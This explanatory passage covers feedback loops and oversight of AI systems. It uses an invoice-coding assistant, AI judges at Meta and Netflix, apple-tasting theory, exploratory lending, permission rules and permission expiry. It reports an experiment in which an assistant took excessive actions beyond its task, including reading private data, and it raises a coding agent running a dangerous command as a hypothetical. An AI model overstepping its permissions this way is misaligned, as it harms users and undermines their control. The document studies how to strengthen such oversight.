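Auditors also need to work without seeing the system's confidence scores. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) considers research on whether remote jobs pay more, in which an AI system labels job adverts as remote or not. Someone checking those labels who can see the salary may be quicker to call a well-paid job remote, which would build the expected result into the supposedly correct labels. Similarly, an auditor who sees that an invoice scored 0.98 might give it the benefit of the doubt.

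A high score could also make an auditor check less. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared figures in short business reports with company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each report. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of reports, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. People may react less strongly, but the experiment is a good reason not to tell auditors the expected error rate.

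Meta uses blind review to evaluate AI agents that answer customers' questions for businesses. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how an AI judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides the label after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of decisions, and experts can overrule them. Meta also plants conversations with known labels in the reviewers' queue.

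Luo and Gao take the share of bad cases a reviewer flags and subtract the share of good cases the reviewer flags. For the invoice clerk, this equals s − f, or 0.38. Someone who flagged cases at random would score 0. Meta's judge had been in use for more than a year when auditors first measured it this way. On failures that were the agent's own fault, it scored −0.022, no better than chance, even though Meta's existing measures of the judge's separate parts had all looked acceptable. The score later rose to 0.550, but so much changed in the meantime that the study can't show which improvement was responsible.

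### A weekly sample that includes rejected work

Netflix's design puts more emphasis on the outputs the system rejects. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge that reviews short explanations of why Netflix recommended a title. If an explanation fails, another model can revise it up to three times before the system drops it. Each week, people rate about 300 explanations, including some that passed first time, some that passed after revision and some that the system dropped. The mix stays the same so that results can be compared from week to week.

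Without the dropped explanations, Netflix could find bad explanations that the judge had approved but not good ones that it had rejected. The invoice company has the same problem. Its assistant may have stopped proposing "Building equipment" for boilers after a few early rejections, even though that code was usually right. An audit of proposed codes wouldn't reveal this, but a sample of codes that the assistant considered and discarded could.

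At least three people rate each explanation, and Netflix treats the majority's answer as correct. It then scores the judge and each rater against those answers. An alert goes off if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This avoids false alarms in difficult weeks, when people disagree more too, but inconsistent raters make the test easier to pass. The judge needs at least 86% if three raters score 90%, 94% and 98%, but only 70% if they score 80%, 90% and 100%.

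No alert went off during a five-week trial, so the trial didn't test whether the alarm would detect real drift. But by reading the explanations, raters repeatedly found problems that the agreement scores missed, such as comparisons between two stand-up shows that had similar tags but came from very different cultures. Some explanations were confusing even though they met every requirement.

### When auditors share the mistake

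All these checks depend on someone knowing the right answer. Suppose 2% of the 9,000 auto-approved invoices are for new boilers, all wrongly coded as repairs, and the auditor learned from the same supervisor as the clerks. In a random sample of 450, the auditor finds 27 other errors and estimates an error rate of 6%, but passes the nine or so boiler invoices. The true rate is 8%, and a larger audit would make the company more confident in the wrong figure. Planted cases would miss the error too, because the company would record the wrong code as the right answer.

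Docyt's measure has this weakness, as Sinha and Pandey acknowledge. A correction counts as good if no other reviewer overturns it, so a mistake that the whole team makes also counts as good. At Meta, the human reviewers' labels eventually always matched the auditors'. Luo and Gao stopped reporting the reviewers' accuracy at that point, calling it "unmeasurable rather than perfect". Perfect agreement could mean that the reviewers had become excellent, or that the audit was no longer independent of them.

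The company therefore needs evidence from outside the group. An accountant who didn't train the clerks could code a sample of invoices directly from the accounting standard, without seeing the assistant's codes. Later events can also help, such as a tax inspection or, in software, a bug report. But these usually cover only some cases, which aren't chosen at random. If the company's external auditor examines only invoices above £10,000, they will never see the one for the £4,800 boiler.

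## How to weaken the loop, and what it costs

An audit can reveal that the assistant is too confident about boilers, but it doesn't stop that confidence from growing. To stop it, the company has to change what the system records, how it updates, which invoices people see, or how people review them. Each change has a drawback, and none corrects every fault.

### Recording where each judgement came from

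The easiest change is to record human verdicts, auto-approvals and outcomes in separate fields. As the earlier 18-of-20 example showed, this stops auto-approvals from raising a score, but it can't correct a score that was already too high.

The system also needs to count each judgement only once. If the clerk approves an invoice, the accounting software reports it as posted, and a nightly import brings it back as a confirmed example, one approval is counted three times. Eleven approvals then become 33, and the counting rule gives 0.97 instead of 0.92, which is enough for auto-approval. If each judgement kept the same identifier as it moved between programs, the assistant could detect the copies. Likewise, one click that posts thirty unread invoices is closer to one judgement than to thirty.

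Language models have the same problem when several reports repeat one observation. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, published in October 2026, trained two small models to estimate probabilities from reports labeled as new measurements or repeats of old ones. A standard version was trained only on the right answers to separate examples. Another version was also trained to keep its answer unchanged after a repeat and to change it by the right amount after a new measurement.

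The researchers then simulated three rounds of feedback. In each round, the model's own conclusion came back as a report, followed by one to three simulated people repeating it. The more confident the model was, the more people repeated it. No new evidence arrived, so a perfect model's answer would not have moved. The table converts the average drift into a change from a starting belief of 50%:

| Model | After standard training | After training to track origins | Reduction in drift |
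|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79% | 59% | 71% |
| Phi-4-mini | 75% | 52% | 91% |

A model could also reduce drift by ignoring every report, but these models still responded to new measurements. After standard training, the difference between their responses to a copy and to a new measurement was only 3% to 7% of the correct size. The extra training raised this to about 77%.

The method depends on accurate labels, which the researchers supplied. If a system labels a repetition as new, it counts the same evidence twice, and the opposite mistake discards new evidence. The researchers did not test wrong or missing labels, and no real people took part. Labelling should be easier in an invoice system than in a chatbot, because software can attach an identifier to a click more reliably than to a remark.

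Rejections need labels too, and Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. For example, a clerk may reject the code "Building equipment" for a boiler invoice because the invoice covers only a service visit. If the assistant records that as a rejection of the code for all boiler work, it may stop proposing the right code for new boilers.

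### Letting old verdicts fade

Fading reduces the weight of each verdict as it ages. It is useful when the right answer changes, such as when a company adopts a new accounting policy, but less useful for correcting a lucky start.

The earlier pattern reached auto-approval with 18 approvals in 20, although the clerk would approve only 80% in the long run. With a half-life of six months, those verdicts count as nine approvals and one rejection after six months without review, so the share approved is still 0.90. Under the counting rule with two imaginary verdicts, the score falls from 0.86 to 0.83 and eventually to 0.50, but the score of a supplier with a perfect record would also fall to 0.50.

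Fading helps only if it sends the pattern back to the clerk. Suppose the company restarts review when the faded count drops to 10, and allows auto-approval again once the pattern has 20 verdicts and a score of at least 0.90. Ignoring further fading during the review, the pattern passes again if the clerk approves at least nine of the next ten proposals. The alternative is to discard the old verdicts and start again. The last column covers the 41 lucky patterns from the earlier example:

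| Old verdicts kept | New verdicts needed | Chance of passing again | Lucky patterns that pass again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 approvals, 1 rejection | 10 | 38% | about 15 |
| None | 20 | 21% | about 8 |

Starting again works better, but it takes 820 reviews instead of 410.

Fading can make the problem worse if the company still logs auto-approvals as approvals. Suppose the system keeps only its latest 100 records. After 180 auto-approvals, both of the clerk's rejections have dropped out and the score is 1.00, whereas with the full history it would have been 0.99.

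Fast fading also makes scores noisier. The table assumes a clerk who approves 80% of proposals:

| Loss of weight with each new verdict | Typical random error in the score | Verdicts needed to close half of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 points | 14 |
| 1% | 2.8 points | 69 |

Helmbold and Long (1991, *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*) analysed learners whose target changes gradually, and judged them by how much change they could tolerate. The faster the target changes, the harder it is to approximate well. A company should therefore fade old verdicts on cost centres, which managers may reorganise every year, faster than those on boilers, which depend on accounting standards that rarely change. No rate of fading will help if the clerk keeps making the same mistake, because new wrong approvals replace the old ones.

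### Capping the history signal

A cap limits how much past approvals can raise the score. In the earlier logistic regression, the boiler invoice had a total of 1.52, with 1.10 from eleven approvals and 0.42 from everything else. If the weights stayed fixed, the score would pass 0.95 after 26 approvals. With the contribution of past approvals capped at 2.0, the total could reach only 2.42, a score of 0.92, so more approvals alone would never bring the invoice to 0.95. A water bill whose wording and amount contributed 1.5 could still reach 0.97.

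The drawback is that the clerk must keep reviewing some suppliers whose codes are always right but whose invoices are vague. The cap can also fail, because online logistic regression adjusts every weight after an approval. If one input marks the supplier as a heating firm, its weight will grow as the clerk approves more boilers. At the earlier learning rate, about 80 more approvals would raise that weight enough to push the score above 0.95. To make the cap hold, a developer must also limit how much verdicts can change the other weights, or train those weights on checked outcomes.

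### Correcting verdicts with reviews and outcomes

Verdicts from random reviews of high-score invoices need the weighting described earlier. In the 18-of-20 example, the clerk later reviewed a random nine of 180 invoices and approved seven. Each of those verdicts stands for twenty invoices, so the estimate is

(18 + 7 × 20) / (20 + 9 × 20) = 0.79

Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.86. The weighted estimate is close to the clerk's true rate of 80%, but partly by luck. If the clerk had approved six of the nine, it would have been 0.69, and if eight, 0.89. The clerk had a 13% chance of approving all nine, which would have given 0.99.

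These weights improve the estimate of what the clerk would approve, but to correct the clerk's mistakes, the system has to let outcomes override verdicts. Suppose the clerk has approved thirty boiler invoices as repairs, and an accountant checks three and finds all three wrong. If the system changes only those three records, the share approved is still 27 out of 30, or 0.90. A separate estimate based on outcomes would work better. With three errors and no correct codes, the counting rule gives 0.20, which is low enough to send every boiler invoice to someone who knows the standard.

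The system must also record checks that find nothing wrong. If the company hears about codes only when someone complains, every recorded outcome will be an error and even a good assistant will look terrible.

### The apple-tasting problem

The company can't correct a score without information about the cases it has been skipping. In Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, a learner must accept or reject each case and learns the right answer only when it accepts, just as someone finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes.

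One solution is to taste some of the apples that look bad. Suppose a learner that always found out the answer would wrongly accept at most M₊ apples and wrongly reject at most M₋. The apple-tasting version also tastes a random fraction q of the apples it would otherwise reject. Over T apples, this wastes at most qT tastings. It takes an average of 1/q wrong rejections before a random tasting exposes each error, which adds at most M₋/q mistakes. The total is at most

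M₊ + qT + M₋/q

This is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), which gives

M₊ + 2√(TM₋)

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) credits this bound to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. If M₊ is 10, M₋ is 4 and there are 10,000 apples, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it would reject. It then makes at most 410 mistakes on average, compared with 14 if it always found out the answer. With a million apples, the limit rises to 4,010 mistakes but falls from 4.1% to 0.4% as a share of all apples.

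Real answers are often noisy, so no rule gets everything right. Researchers then measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those the best available rule would make. Raman and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable regret lies between

√(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T)

L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that even the best learner might have to make with full feedback and no noise. If L is 4 and T is 10,000, the limits are about 71 and 1,821. The range is wide, but both limits grow more slowly than the number of cases, so regret per case shrinks.

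The difficulty depends on which answer is rare. The learner can taste everything and make a single mistake if only one kind of apple is bad, but if only one kind is good, it must search through bad apples, and its mistakes grow with √T. The two problems are equally easy with full feedback.

A learner that can choose the order of cases may do much better. Suppose a lender knows that everyone above some credit score will repay and everyone below it will default, but doesn't know the cutoff. It can start with the highest score and work down until someone defaults, making only one bad loan. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) prove that as the number of cases, n, increases, the number of mistakes stays constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly with √n, or grows in proportion to n, depending on the set of possible rules. Choosing the order helps little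 when one good kind of case is hidden among many that look equally bad. When answers are noisy, as loan repayments are, the best achievable regret is roughly proportional to √n or n.

The tasting doesn't have to be random if some rule fits the answers perfectly. In that case, according to *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, a learner without randomness can succeed whenever one that uses it can.

The invoice assistant can apply the same idea by sending some high-score invoices to the clerk instead of approving them automatically, and by occasionally proposing a code it has almost stopped using, such as "Building equipment" for boilers. Unlike the taste of an apple, a clerk's verdict may be wrong, so someone who knows the accounting standard needs to judge the boiler proposals.

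### Lending to people the model would reject

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how an overcautious lender can stay that way. The paper simulates a new bank that needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. The bank lent to everyone above a chosen credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820, trained a model on 10,000 sampled scores, and then used the model to decide who got loans. When the starting cutoff was 650 or more, the resulting decisions were essentially useless however much data the bank collected. Lower cutoffs could lead to nearly ideal decisions.

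Repeated training may not fix this. Some learning methods change a decision rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data. If every accepted borrower repays, the bank sees no mistakes and has no reason to accept anyone it used to reject.

Kilbertus and colleagues recommend an "exploring" policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. In principle, accepting every hundredth applicant regardless of score would be enough. The bank gives more weight to results from applicants who were less likely to be accepted. A very small chance of acceptance protects the bank from losses but makes its estimates unreliable, because they depend heavily on a few repayments or defaults. The bank can still lend to everyone the model expects to repay and choose randomly only among the rest.

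Trials cost money before they bring any benefit. In the paper's formula, the bank gains 0.3 units from a repaid loan and loses 0.7 from a default. Suppose it makes 100 trial loans in each of two groups it has always rejected. One group repays 40% of the time, so the bank loses 30 units. The other repays 80% of the time, so the bank gains 10. The bank recovers the net loss of 20 units after 200 more loans to the second group.

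Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, limit such losses by setting a maximum share of accepted applicants who may default. Their method divides applicants into familiar kinds, for which the lender has seen enough outcomes, and unfamiliar kinds. If the overall limit is α and the lender holds defaults among familiar applicants to a stricter limit α₁, the number of trials is

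accepted familiar applicants × (α − α₁) / (1 − α)

Suppose a lender limits defaults to 15% of all loans and 10% of loans to familiar applicants. If it accepts 850 familiar applicants, it can also make 50 trial loans. Even if all 50 default, there are at most 135 defaults (85 plus 50) among 900 loans, which is 15%.

The researchers tested the method on data about Californians' incomes and on German credit records. For each method, they hid the outcomes of the applicants it rejected. In the income data, earning more than $50,000 counted as repaying a loan.

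| Method | Revenue per round, income data (thousands) | Bad cases among those accepted | Revenue per round, German data (thousands) | Bad cases among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues, four versions | 71.5 to 74.7 | 15% | 6.4 to 9.4 | 11% |
| Similar limit, no exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 8.7 | 13% |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44.9 | 12% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Ideal model with all outcomes | 75.7 | 14% | 9.7 | 15% |

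The limit worked, and exploration cost little. It is less clear that exploration increased revenue, because the difference in revenue with and without it was small compared with the variation between runs. On the income data, exploration narrowed the gap between the method's acceptance rates for qualified Black and White applicants from 11 percentage points to between 6 and 8.

The guarantee holds only if the starting policy already meets the limit and each round has enough cases to cover the different kinds of applicant. A small company that buys two boilers a year would have too few cases to rely on it.

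### Who pays for a trial

When a trial loan fails, the bank loses money, and the borrower may end up with debt and a damaged credit record. A bank that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm. Most of the people who benefit are later applicants from the same group.

In a criminal court, the harm from experimenting falls on people who have no say in it. Releasing a defendant as an experiment puts the public at risk, and detaining one takes away their freedom. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip, and say that random decisions in criminal justice need a wider ethical debate. A court can instead compare strict and lenient judges or set worst-case limits on the missing outcomes, as described earlier, though both leave more uncertainty than an experiment would.

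Trials that add a safeguard are much easier to justify than trials that remove one. Reviewing an invoice that would normally be auto-approved takes the clerk a little time. Proposing a doubtful accounting code also carries little risk, provided the assistant can't post it without review. But a coding agent shouldn't run a dangerous command on a real project to find out whether the developer would have objected. It can test the command on a disposable copy or ask the developer first.

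### Asking people less often

Reviewers may pay more attention if they make fewer decisions and each decision matters more. Claude Code users do reject plans far more often than permission prompts, though this could have other explanations. The right time to ask may be partway through a task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred being asked then to a single confirmation at the end.

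When a reviewer approves a plan, that one approval covers many steps, so the system should record it as approval of the plan, not of each command the agent later runs.

Another way to ask people less often is to let them set rules in advance. Yan tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which 113 people supervised an assistant that took seven actions beyond its task. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

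| How people gave permission | Excessive actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A language model chose what to ask about | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| They wrote rules first | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked excessive actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people who decided on everything, and 14.5 points lower than those with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved was too small to distinguish from zero. The automated reviewer had flagged all seven excessive actions, so people in that group also made the final decisions about them.

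The rules failed mostly because most of them left the decision to a person. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules. The assistant carried out 148 excessive actions in this group. People had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The clearest case is private information, where both actions were excessive, so choosing "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". The assistant read private data in 36 of 70 cases. People may have chosen "ask" as a precaution because they didn't know what requests were coming.

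The experiment used four broad categories and a simulated day, and three of the categories mixed necessary and excessive actions, so it doesn't show that all rules written by users work badly. Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated decisions and offer a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one person. That is safer than silently treating approvals as permission, but a tired user could approve the suggested rule without reading it.

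### Rotating reviewers

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating the people who review AI-written code, checking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates beside data on later defects. They did not test any of these measures.

Rotating clerks should help if one person has become used to a particular assistant, and assigning them at random would also make it easier to see which clerks miss more errors. The drawback is lost expertise, since a new clerk may not know what the heating firm usually does. Rotation also doesn't correct a mistake that every clerk makes, and if all the clerks see hundreds of similar invoices, they may all stop reading carefully.

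A long run of approvals is also weak evidence of carelessness. If 97% of proposals deserve approval, a perfect reviewer has a 22% chance of approving the next 50 in a row. If only 90% deserve it, the chance is about 0.5%. The company therefore needs an independent estimate of the proposals' quality before it can decide which runs look suspicious.

### Letting permissions expire

An agent's permission to act without asking can outlast the reason it was granted. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them dynamically or letting them expire.

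The simplest remedy is to put a time limit on an approval, but the approval can then expire in the middle of a task or last long after the task is finished. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also suggests limiting the number of times an approval can be used and revoking it when circumstances change. The company could end auto-approval for the heating firm after a year, after 50 invoices, or when the firm starts selling something new.

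Short limits bring back the problem of too many requests. If the company has 200 patterns and requires 20 fresh verdicts for each, annual expiry takes 4,000 reviews a year and monthly expiry takes 48,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that excessive requests cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad permissions that the system remembers. The company could set longer limits for minor, reversible decisions and shorter ones for decisions that could do serious harm.

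Expiry should also be kept separate from revocation. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026), a paper on access to web applications, treats an expired permission as one without enough recent evidence, which new evidence can restore. A revoked permission needs explicit approval before ordinary evidence counts again. Twenty routine approvals could renew the invoice assistant's expired permission for water bills, but they shouldn't renew a permission that the company withdrew because an accountant found the boiler code was wrong.

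### Which remedy reaches which fault

| Fault | Remedy that reaches it | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system counts auto-approvals as human approvals | Separate fields for verdicts, auto-approvals and outcomes | Adds no new verdicts |
| The system counts one judgement several times | An identifier that follows each judgement | Depends on accurate records of origin |
| Old verdicts no longer match current practice | Fading or expiry, followed by fresh review | More reviews and noisier scores |
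| Past approvals outweigh the invoice itself | A cap on the history signal | Other inputs can learn the same pattern |
| A lucky start leads to auto-approval | Random review of high-score cases, with weights | Reviewers' time and noisy estimates |
| Early rejections eliminate a good option | Occasional trials of low-score options | Failed trials, which are sometimes unacceptable |
| The clerk follows the displayed score | Review without the score | The clerk loses a useful guide when the score is right |
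| The clerk stops reading | Fewer and larger decisions, or rotation | Little direct evidence that either works |
| All the reviewers share a mistake | Outcomes from an independent expert | Expensive, slow and available for few cases |
| Retraining on accepted outputs removes variety | Some original data in every round | Preserves faults in the original data |
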